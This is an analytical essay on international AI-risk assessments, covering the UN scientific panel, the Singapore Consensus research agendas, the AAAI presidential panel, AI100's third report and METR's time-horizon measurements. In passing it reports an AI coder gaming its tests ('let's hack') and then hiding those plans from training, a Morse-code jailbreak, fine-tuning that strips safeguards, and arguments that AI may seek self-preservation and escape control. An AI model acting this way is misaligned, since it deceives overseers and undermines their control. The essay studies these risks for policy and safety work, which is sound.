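China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. Members do not always work in the country they are counted under. Hoda Heidari, for example, is counted under Iran but was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when she helped to write the 2025 Safety Report. China and the United States together have 10 per cent of the seats, while their territory holds about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters. No earlier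 panel had kept the job of judging AI so separate from the ability to build it. This answers the complaint, made about both Asilomar meetings, that the people with a stake in a technology were setting its agenda, but it also leaves the panel with fewer people who have inside knowledge of the most advanced systems.

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as chairs. Ressa, a journalist, had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines the previous September.

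At least four other members had worked on the Safety Report as writers or advisers: Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, had been the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Agreement between the two texts therefore does not mean that two independent groups reached the same result.

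### A mandate without prescriptions or weapons

The panel is meant to document scientific agreement and disagreement in a way that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It must publish a report every year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year, the Assembly's president told members in a briefing. Panel members promise not to take instructions from any government.

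It is hard for a panel to stay relevant to policy for long without recommending any. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) generally describes options, such as training for regulators or databases of AI accidents. But it also says that agentic AI is a change that "demands action", and that "the most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate the design of systems that spread persuasive content instead of moderating the content. Most readers would call that a recommendation. Deciding which shift is the most urgent requires a judgement about values as well as evidence.

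The resolution also limits the panel to civilian uses of AI, so its members left out autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological misuse that concerns armed forces. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting had also kept biological weapons off their agenda, and the first AI100 panel did not cover military AI. A government that wants to know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe would presumably want to know how the armed forces of nuclear powers use it, but this panel is not allowed to cover that.

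### Catastrophic risk in the preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July, four months before the third AI100 report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

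The panel's main judgement about catastrophe is that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel describes two ways this could happen. AI may allow people with little training to do serious harm, for example in biotechnology or cyberattacks. People may also lose control of AI agents, because people lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. The panel warns that this second risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot manage it adequately.

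The UN panel also describes how AI could become more dangerous by speeding up its own development. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to accelerate AI development and produce systems that are harder to control because they might eventually outsmart people. This is a cautious version of the intelligence explosion, an idea the AAAI panel viewed with scepticism in 2009. The UN panel treats the forecast as a reason for concern but does not endorse it.

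The United Nations panel gives little evidence for its warning about loss of control. It lists 386 references, but its paragraph headed "Loss of control" cites none of them. Later, the members write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, but they cite only a 2015 paper by researchers at MIRI and elsewhere, which can only show that the problem was unsolved then. The claim is probably right, since the Safety Report, published five months before the panel's text, surveyed the recent research and also found that nobody had solved the problem.

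The panel also omits the Safety Report's most reassuring finding, that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control. Perhaps the members no longer believed it, because AI had advanced in the meantime. They describe how a new model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The members may instead have run out of space or time. Bengio led both groups, so readers could fairly expect an explanation.

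Newspapers reported a stronger warning than the panel had written. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed to the panel a warning that nothing guarantees AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Shein called this a "startling conclusion" of the assessment. The wording is close to Bengio's own statement in the United Nations press release (2026). The nearest sentence in the panel's text is that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is a much weaker claim, since an agent can disobey an instruction without hurting anyone.

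Even Bengio's version is weaker than it sounds. Science cannot guarantee that a new technology will never cause a catastrophe, so his statement would be true whether the chance were one in two or one in a million. In the same press release, Ressa went further and described the risks "to our species" as too high, but neither she nor the panel gave a figure.

### Where the UN panel admits doubt

A disclaimer at the front describes the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. The members affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The same phrase appears in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an earlier UN advisory body, and seems to have been copied from there. The wording indicates that some members disagreed with part of the text, but not which part.

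The panel is much more open about disagreement on some subjects than on others. It presents forecasts of AI's effect on the economy that differ by a factor of ten or more, and explains which assumptions cause the difference. It also lists gaps in the evidence on productivity, jobs, the environment, supply chains, the effectiveness of regulation, AI's effects on people and societies, and biological and chemical attacks by people outside governments. On such attacks, the members write that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

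The list of gaps does not include loss of control. The panel does not mention that some experts consider it implausible, although the resolution calls for the panel to document disagreements and the Safety Report had described this one at length. The preliminary report covers economists' disagreements over growth in far more detail than AI researchers' disagreements over extinction. The members describe the listed gaps as examples, and they had only three months. The same omission would be strange in their first full report, which is due in 2027.

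### The comparison with the climate panel

A member of the 2021 AI100 panel had compared that study to the IPCC, the climate panel. The two newer bodies resemble the IPCC more closely because governments have a formal role in both, but they give governments much less power over the wording of their reports than the IPCC does.

| | Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments in choosing people | Nominate advisers, who do not write | Appoint all 40 authors | Nominate authors, whom an elected group of scientists selects |
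| Last word on the text | The chair | The panel | Authors on the chapters, governments on the summary |
| Pace | About once a year | Once a year, plus briefs | A full cycle every five to seven years |
| Governments accept the findings | No | No | Yes |

The IPCC's authors write long technical chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from member governments then go through the summary with the authors line by line, and a sentence stays in only if no government still objects to it. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters.

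This is stricter than the 90 per cent rule at Asilomar, which would allow 19 of the IPCC's 195 members to object. If each of the 195 independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a given sentence, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14 per cent. In practice the delegates bargain, so a disputed sentence is more likely to become vague than to disappear. A statement that people lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous AI might become a statement that such methods would benefit from further research. Governments that host AI companies would have an obvious interest in the vaguer version.

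The same procedure would have given the United States a veto in 2026. Under Bengio's rules, a government can withdraw but cannot remove any text from the report. This is a large advantage when the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, does not want to take part.

In exchange, the IPCC gets commitment from governments. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it a year later when it negotiates a treaty. The biologists of 1975 had committed themselves in much the same way. No government has committed itself to anything in the Safety Report or the UN panel's text, so any government can praise the science in public and ignore it in negotiations.

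The IPCC's process might also be too slow for AI. The IPCC takes five years to produce a report, spending most of that time on the chapters and only a week or two on the line-by-line approval meeting. A report on AI that took five years would describe outdated systems. Bengio's team stopped writing the first full edition of its report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a high score on a test of abstract reasoning, which many experts, including Bengio, had recently thought out of reach. He had to add a note telling readers that AI had improved since the team assessed the risks. Governments could leave an annual report to the scientists and approve only a page or two of findings.

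The IPCC's practice of attaching numbers to words would be easier to copy. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent. When the Safety Report describes a "modest-likelihood risk", one reader may think of 1 per cent and another of 20. Climate scientists have long records and tested models to support their numbers, and nobody has anything like that for loss of control over AI. Even so, a wide range of probabilities with an honest explanation would be clearer than an adjective.

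In the United Nations' July press release, Guterres urged all leaders to use the panel's evidence "to act together, and without delay".

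## 2025: The Singapore Consensus on safety research priorities

On 26 April 2025, three months after the first full International AI Safety Report came out, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on which AI safety problems most needed research. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, organised the one-day meeting with support from the digital ministry. SCAI's *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety*, the event's web page, had listed only 50 participants. The timing probably helped attendance. Teo (2025), Singapore's digital minister, said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* that some 8,500 people were in the country for a large machine-learning conference.

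At a summit in Paris that February, the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration on AI (Euronews, 2025). The researchers in Singapore had an easier job than the diplomats, because they only had to name problems worth studying, not say what governments should do about them.

### Who took part and how they wrote the text

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had contributors from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Others came from research institutions, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They all contributed in a personal capacity, so their participation did not commit any company or government. None came from the large Chinese companies that build AI models, but staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei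 contributed at the second meeting, in May 2026, and are listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, two professors from Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had co-written the research agenda from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. The committee drew on the Safety Report and 13 other sets of research proposals, several from AI companies. It sent the draft to all the participants, then revised it several times in response to written comments and the discussion in Singapore. The final version came out on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting.

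The drafters say they aimed for "points of broad consensus", but they describe no vote or threshold like the 90 per cent rule at Asilomar, and they do not list the proposals they dropped. Readers therefore have to trust the drafters' judgement of the comments, and cannot tell from the final text whether a participant agreed or just got tired of arguing.

The participants did not have to agree about the danger. The Singapore Consensus quotes the Safety Report on how widely experts differ over the likelihood of losing control of AI, and gives this disagreement as a reason for more research on measuring the risk.

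### Three groups of problems

The first group, risk assessment, is about finding out how much harm a system could do. One of its problems is how to let outsiders test a company's model when neither side trusts the other. Somebody may steal the model if the company hands it over, and the company can train the model to pass if the auditors hand over their questions. The Singapore Consensus calls for a secure set-up in which the auditors cannot copy the model and the company cannot see the exact tests. It says engineers could build one, but nobody had settled how much access each kind of test requires.

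The second group is about building trustworthy systems, and much of it concerns the difficulty of telling a machine what people want. The Singapore Consensus cites a case in which an AI system that was supposed to solve programming problems looked for flaws in how its work was scored. It wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and produced programs that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them and kept cheating. Researchers want to find the loopholes in a scoring rule before AI systems find them.

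Control, the third group, covers monitoring and intervention once a system is running. Its hardest problem is how people can supervise a system more capable than they are. One idea is a chain in which people check a modest AI, which checks a stronger one, and so on. If the chain has five links, each works with 95 per cent probability and their failures are independent, the whole chain works only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). Adding links reduces the difference in ability between each overseer and the system it checks, but it also creates more points where the chain can fail. The Singapore Consensus called for researchers to measure such probabilities for real systems and warned that the method might not work at all on AI far beyond human ability.

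The Consensus also makes a more radical suggestion, to avoid building the most dangerous kind of system. It describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very good at that one task but not autonomous. Both are easy to control. Engineers could therefore make AI safer by leaving out any one of the three properties. The obstacle is commercial. The Consensus notes that developers are concentrating on more powerful general-purpose agents, which combine all three.

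### What rivals would share, and what the drafters left out

Throughout, the Singapore Consensus identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. It credits the idea to Ben Bucknall and colleagues, who had asked where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on AI safety. The model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus exchange safety information because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Examples in AI include agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious accidents, and warnings to other developers that a new system could help criminals.

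The Singapore Consensus labels some of its entries as work that companies would be willing to share, but this was not a condition for inclusion. It also covers better methods for drawing out a model's most harmful abilities, which companies would hesitate to share and which it describes as potentially sensitive.

Mutual interest, if used as a test, would have excluded a lot of research. Suppose that sharing a safety technique cuts the chance of a rival's disaster by one percentage point, and that the public backlash from such a disaster would cost the sharing company $500 million. Sharing is worth $5 million to that company, so it should share a technique that gives it a $2 million advantage but keep one that gives it a $20 million advantage. The most valuable techniques may well be ones it should keep. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that agreeing on research and sharing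 much of it comes at "little to no competitive cost", but they also write that doubts about reliability are a leading reason why businesses hesitate to use AI agents. If they are right about those doubts, the first company to solve reliability will win customers, which gives it a good reason to keep the solution to itself.

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research topics that concern general-purpose AI, aim to make it more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and attract broad agreement. It excludes policy research but states that technical solutions would not be sufficient for safety, so the omission is not a judgement that law or economics matter less. Leaving policy out probably made agreement easier, since Chinese and American researchers can more readily agree on how to test a model than on who should pay when it causes harm.

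### The 2015 and 2025 agendas compared

| Problem | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Singapore, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a system meets its specification | Central; includes AI that rewrites itself | Still a goal, but out of reach for the most advanced systems |
| Specifying the right goal | A robot vacuum cleaner that re-dumps dirt | Real systems that cheat on their scoring |
| Security | Software flaws and hackers | Also tricking models with cunning prompts, and removing their safeguards |
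| Keeping control | Shutdown, correction and containers | The same, plus AI systems that supervise other AI systems |
| Measuring abilities and risks | A few remarks on forecasting and test-beds | One of the three main groups |
| Understanding a trained system | How learned concepts carry over to new situations | Its internal workings, and whether its written reasoning is honest |
| Tracing AI in the world | Absent | Watermarks, identification of AI agents, accident records |
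| Economics | The opening topic, including policies for people without work | Only the measurement of effects on jobs, inequality and markets |
| Law and ethics | Liability, weapons, privacy and professional duties | How to make AI systems follow the law and balance people's preferences |

The technical core of the 2015 agenda survived almost unchanged in the Singapore Consensus. Both separate "did I build the system right?" from "did I build the right system?", and both quote Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 remark that society will reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Russell and Tegmark helped write both, so this continuity is weaker evidence than it looks that the 2015 agenda identified the right problems.

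Most of the new entries follow from the way companies now build AI. Russell and colleagues mostly imagined engineers who write a specification and then check a design against it. A large language model instead learns from an enormous quantity of text, and its makers find out afterwards what it can do. The Singapore Consensus mentions a model that refused to explain how to build bombs but did so when users wrote to it in Morse code, which researchers noticed only after the model's release. Measurement, a side issue in 2015, had therefore become a third of the agenda. The agenda also had to cover models that anyone can download. Researchers had found that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful material could often undo the safeguards on such models.

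The Singapore Consensus puts less emphasis on mathematical proof than the 2015 agenda did. Self-modifying AI, which the earlier agenda discussed at some length, gets only a couple of sentences, in an entry on systems that accept correction.

The treatment of economics, law and ethics changed most. The 2015 agenda had covered what governments should do as well as what AI would do, including whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work. The Singapore Consensus called for field studies of AI's effect on employment but did not cover what to do with the results. It also treated law as something machines should learn to obey, rather than as a set of rules for companies. The hosts were still interested in the wider questions. When the group met again in 2026, Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, named jobs as one of her government's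 four main concerns about AI.

### The 2026 edition

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries. Bengio and colleagues updated the agenda and added a fourth group of problems, societal resilience, which covers preparation for harms that nobody manages to prevent. It had previously been a short part of the section on control. They added it partly because of downloadable models, which they estimate trail the best closed ones by three to 12 months. Companies can monitor the use of their own services, but not of models on other people's computers. After a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, society may therefore have between a few months and a year to repair software or tighten the screening of DNA orders before everyone can have that ability.

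The contributors kept the 2025 conclusion that current abilities "remain insufficient" for loss of control, again citing the Safety Report. But they expressed more concern in the surrounding text, which mentions agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs and "credible fears" among scientists that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species on the internet.

The 2026 edition also calls for research into how plausible and how near an unmanageable intelligence explosion is. Some members of the AAAI panel had asked for much the same in 2009, when the idea was hypothetical. By 2026 companies were using their own models to develop new ones and to run safety tests, and contributors wanted basic figures on this, such as how research work is divided between people and AI. The chapter on control no longer has an entry on corrigibility, which both earlier agendas included.

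A companion report sets out ten principles for companies that use AI agents. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent gets access only to what its task requires, so an agent that books flights should not be able to read the company's payroll.

According to the new edition, researchers had predicted some of the previous year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the danger, but market incentives alone did not make companies act. Its example is sexual images of children, where the science of prevention is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is that companies have not adopted it. Regulation might help more there than better research would, but the Consensus leaves out research on regulation.

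### Has it had any effect?

The clearest result of the first Consensus is the second one. Its effect on anything else is hard to show.

Singapore presented the three groups of problems to other governments at a ministerial meeting a month later. According to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, participants appreciated the presentation and recognised the value of such meetings. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI website, IMDA officials call the Consensus a roadmap and a common language for governments, but give no example of a ministry or funder that had used it.

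Funding would be better evidence of the Consensus's influence, but no grant call that cites it has come to light. In her 2026 speech Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for projects that the Consensus had prioritised, without naming a funder or an amount. Singapore announced in January 2026 that it would put more than S$1 billion (about US$779 million) into public AI research by 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). But its national strategy had already made research a main aim in 2023, so the government might have spent the money anyway. AI Singapore also has a grant call for research on AI governance, described in its *AI Research-Governance*, but it announced the call on 15 April 2025, 11 days before the participants met. The call also pairs AI researchers with scholars from the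 social sciences and humanities, whose subjects the Consensus mostly left out.

Incident reporting is the most plausible case of the Consensus influencing policy. The 2025 document proposed that companies and countries pool records of serious AI incidents. In September 2026, a Singaporean minister named incident reporting as something countries could agree on (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). A month later the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme to other leaders (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The same government had hosted both meetings, so the Consensus may have put the idea on its agenda. But the idea came from earlier work, which officials could have read for themselves, and nobody has shown that the Consensus led to the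 proposal.

### A list of priorities without an order

The obvious objection to the Consensus is that it does not set priorities. The conference's official page, also titled *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gave the aim as "identifying and prioritising" areas of research, and IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* describes the result as the problems "considered to be of highest priority". Yet the 2025 text runs from watermarks on AI-generated pictures to the moral reasoning of idealised agents, and it puts none of its topics above the others. A foundation that can afford ten projects would learn from it that all of them are worthwhile. (The 2015 agenda had no ranking either, but its authors called their lists mere examples.)

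One reply is that a group may have no overall ranking, even if each member has one. For example, a group might split into three equal camps. The first ranks testing above control and control above resilience, the second ranks control, resilience, testing, and the third ranks resilience, testing, control. Two-thirds of the group then prefer testing to control, two-thirds prefer control to resilience, and two-thirds prefer resilience to testing. Whichever topic is ranked first, a majority would prefer a different one. The best order also depends on the funder, since a chip maker and a public health agency can usefully fund different research.

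Bengio and colleagues partly answered the objection in 2026. They sorted the agenda into seven policy areas, such as cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control, and picked out the most urgent research in each. The list still has roughly 35 research directions and does not rank the seven areas, and they concede that contributors disagree about how to prioritise them.

The Singapore Consensus could have shown where its contributors disagreed, for example by reporting how each would divide 100 points among the topics. A funder could then see whether a topic with an average of 20 points got 20 from everyone, or 100 from a fifth of the group and none from the rest.

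## 2025–2026: The AAAI panel and the third One Hundred Year Study report

In March 2025, the AAAI published the findings of a new presidential panel. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and the association's outgoing president, announced them at its annual conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The association's first presidential panel, 16 years earlier, had judged a large-scale loss of control unlikely and published only a short report by its chairs. Rossi's panel produced 17 chapters.

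According to AAAI (2025), Rossi invited 24 experienced AI researchers to work with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025. They held monthly calls and met in person for one day. Small teams wrote the chapters, which range from hardware and robots to geopolitics. Fifteen outsiders helped with particular chapters, including Yoshua Bengio, who contributed to the one on AGI. The introduction mentions no vote, and a disclaimer says only that the findings are the members' opinions, not their employers'.

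Rossi calls the group "very diverse", which is true of the countries its members worked in, but they were all AI researchers. Seven of the 25, counting Rossi, had sat on the 2009 panel, including its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Four worked for IBM, Microsoft or Sony and none for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although employees of Google and Nvidia contributed to a few chapters. The panel therefore had little inside knowledge of the companies whose methods it was judging.

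### What 475 researchers thought about AGI

The panel also surveyed the AAAI's community and got 475 replies. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. The AAAI's account of the survey gives no response rate.

In the result that made the news, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches, which means building AI with more computing power and data, would produce AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Sam Altman's remark that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view" and Dario Amodei's that AGI might arrive as early as 2026. It concluded that the scepticism of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, "appears backed by a majority of academics in the field".

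The figure probably represents far fewer people than the headlines implied. TechSpot reported it as the view of 76 per cent of 475 researchers, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose robots. The AAAI does not say how many chose ethics and safety, but the number seems to have been about 160, because most of the published percentages match whole numbers of people out of 160 (75 per cent is 120 people and 58.75 per cent is 94). If a similar third of the sample answered the AGI questions, the 76 per cent were about 120 people who had chosen to give their opinion on AGI.

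The question was also about a method rather than a date, so a person who expected a better method to be invented within a year could answer "very unlikely", as could a person who thought AGI impossible. Respondents may also have understood AGI differently, since the field still had no formal definition of it or agreed tests for it, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. "Current approaches" was ambiguous too, because in early 2025 companies had just begun to sell models trained to reason at length before answering, which some respondents might have counted as more scaling and others as something new.

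Many respondents thought AGI would need symbolic AI, an older tradition in which a program reasons with explicit facts and rules. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority did not expect neural networks alone to reach human-level intelligence. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought at least half the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. This may partly reflect who belongs to the AAAI. Several of Rossi's panellists had built their careers on symbolic AI, among them Eugene Freuder, a pioneer of constraint programming.

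Researchers can doubt scaling and still think AI is dangerous. Stuart Russell, who was on the panel, said that the vast investments in scaling had "always seemed to me to be misplaced", because nobody had made a comparable effort to understand the results. He has also spent a decade warning that people could lose control of AI.

Seventy per cent of respondents opposed halting research on AGI until people had a way to control it fully, but 82 per cent wanted any AGI that a private company developed to be under public control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52 per cent held both opinions. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that the majority against a halt included people who thought nobody could enforce one, so some of them may have considered a halt desirable in principle.

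Respondents also had to choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 77 per cent chose the second. The wording favoured that answer, because few people would say they preferred an unacceptable balance. Van der Weij posted the result on an online forum about AI risk and had not seen anyone else mention the survey there.

### Loss of control, 16 years later

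Russell and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. Their chapter gives the argument for expecting a loss of control, which Horvitz and Selman neither stated nor answered in 2009.

Conitzer and Russell start from what they call the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and could no longer eat. They argue that people are likely to make the same kind of mistake when they give a machine an objective, so the machine will probably pursue something they do not want. Almost any objective also gives the machine a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, and people will not be able to stop a machine that is more capable than they are at everything. They quote Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

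The argument is weakest in the middle, where Conitzer and Russell call self-preservation and acquiring resources "logical necessities" for almost any objective. This is too strong, because an AI that has to answer one question in the next ten seconds gains nothing from taking over a data centre. The danger is greater for systems that pursue goals over weeks or months, and also depends on which goals training tends to produce, as Bengio's Safety Report had pointed out two months earlier.

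Conitzer and Russell also explain why their colleagues had avoided the subject. AI had gone through several "winters", when over-promising had damaged its reputation, so researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. This explanation fits the mood of the 2009 panel, but it doesn't show that the panel was wrong, since professional caution can lead people to a correct conclusion.

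| | 2009 panel | 2025 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Consider AI's long-term effects, including fears about loss of control | Describe where AI research is heading |
| Members, with chairs | 25 | 25 |
| Who led the work on control | David McAllester | Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell |
| Likelihood of loss of control | "Overall skepticism" | No estimate |
| Argument given | None | Badly specified objectives |
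| Message about the risks | Tell outsiders that radical outcomes are unlikely | Risks are more urgent, and the means to address them are lacking |

In the 2025 chapter, Conitzer and Russell treat loss of control as a serious research problem but never say how likely it is, so the chapter does not contradict the earlier verdict. They ask what early warning signs would show that AI systems "are escaping human control", and whether it is hopeless to try to prove that a neural network meets a safety requirement. The 2009 panel had also wanted better verification methods.

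Much of the difference comes from who wrote the text. In 2009 the chairs left McAllester's opinion out of their summary, whereas Russell co-chaired his own chapter. The seven people who served on both panels may have changed their minds, or they may have left the subject to Russell. The chapter on robots, chaired by Alan Mackworth, one of the seven, offers a little more evidence. The chapter reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building embodied agents that match or exceed human performance. Four members of Rossi's panel had also sat on the 2016 AI100 panel, which thought superhuman robots were probably impossible.

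In the survey's published answers, respondents most often named misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge (75 per cent), followed by privacy (59 per cent) and responsibility (49 per cent). The AAAI's summary has no figure for loss of control, so it is unclear whether few people chose it or the form did not offer it. Seventy-two per cent favoured technical research as a way to make AI safer, and 61 per cent favoured regulation.

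### AI100's third panel

The One Hundred Year Study published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired a panel of 12, five fewer than in 2016 or 2021. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel included Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell; Toby Walsh, who had also served in 2021; and Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher. Iyad Rahwan, who studies how people and machines affect each other, was also a member.

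As before, a standing committee recruited the panel. AI100 now lists Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, as the committee's chair. The new panel also overlapped with Rossi's. Wooldridge had served on Rossi's panel and co-chaired its chapter on AI agents, and Norvig had contributed to its chapter on AGI. Both panels doubt that scaling will continue to work as it has, but because of this overlap their findings are not independent.

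Wooldridge's panel answered the study's 12 standing questions and compared its answers with those from 2021. It also chose 12 main takeaways, and *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reprints them. In one, the panel writes that AI is already transforming software development, mathematics and the creative industries, fields people had believed were beyond its reach. In another, it admits that few people predicted where AI would be today, and expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues. It warns that the report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

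### Risks once seen as science fiction

The panel's tenth takeaway is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while existing ethical concerns need increasing attention. This is a clear change of tone for AI100, whose 2016 panel contrasted real AI with films to reassure readers and whose 2021 panel barely discussed loss of control.

The panel does not name the risks in this takeaway, but its other takeaways suggest some candidates, including cyberattacks. The panel calls cybersecurity a major area for the abuse of AI and, separately, an area in which powerful AI systems might themselves cause real-world harm. Part of its evidence is that AI systems have found serious security flaws in code. Attackers could use this ability to find flaws to exploit, but the people who maintain the code can also use it to fix them first.

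Another candidate is military AI, which the panel says has gone from hypothetical speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". The evidence here is stronger, since armies are already using the technology. The takeaway also covers a subject that AI100's first panel and the UN's panel had left out.

The AAAI panel had made a similar point in 2025, when Conitzer and Russell wrote that some futuristic ideas about AI were no longer futuristic and gave specific cases of harm. Romance scammers now use AI to change their faces during live calls. Researchers flipped a sign in a system meant to avoid toxic molecules, which made it generate highly toxic ones. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack.

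In all three cases, a person decided what the AI should do. These cases show that AI can make a malicious person more dangerous, which is one route to a catastrophe, but they are not evidence that people will lose control of AI. None of AI100's 12 takeaways mentions extinction or loss of control, or gives a probability, so they do not show that AI100 now considers either one likely. The UN panel, by contrast, had warned directly about loss of control in July.

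### Scaling limits and a doubling every 3.6 months

Wooldridge's panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but thinks scaling is running into limits. Developers are short of new, high-quality data, and the computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

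Ten days later METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published what looks like the opposite result in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. Bengio's team had cited a doubling every seven months in February, which is a little more than a threefold increase in a year.

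METR's researchers had introduced the measure in March 2025. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. It doesn't measure how long the model runs. The highest horizon that METR reported in November 2026 for a public model was 27 hours. In March 2025 the best figure had been about an hour.

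The two findings are compatible, mainly because scaling is only one way to lengthen time horizons. If developers get less from adding data, they can still make models more capable through, for example, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Wooldridge's panel itself says that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning, and it never predicts that progress will slow.

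A small gain in reliability can also produce a large gain in time horizon. A model with an independent 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work will finish a 6.6-hour task half the time, since 0.9 to the power of 6.6 is about 0.5. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, the horizon rises to 13.5 hours, and at 2.5 per cent it is about 27 hours. The time horizon has then quadrupled, even though the rise in the model's success rate on a one-hour task, from 90 to 97.5 per cent, might look like diminishing returns. Real tasks are messier than this, but the same effect should apply to any long job in which one mistake can spoil the rest.

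METR's tasks also cover only part of what people do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although it measures software engineering. Epoch AI, a research group, studied whether progress has sped up and found acceleration on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on a fourth test, which developers had not targeted in the same way, but it had too little early data on that test to be confident. The AAAI's panel had warned more generally in 2025 that benchmark results do not necessarily carry over to new domains.

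This last explanation has limits, because METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score. Software is also a particularly important field, because AI companies could use better programmers to build better AI. Long time horizons are also hard to measure. METR (2026) said in its progress report for February that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. Its researchers have had to keep adding longer tasks, so an estimate of 27 hours is less certain than one of 27 minutes.

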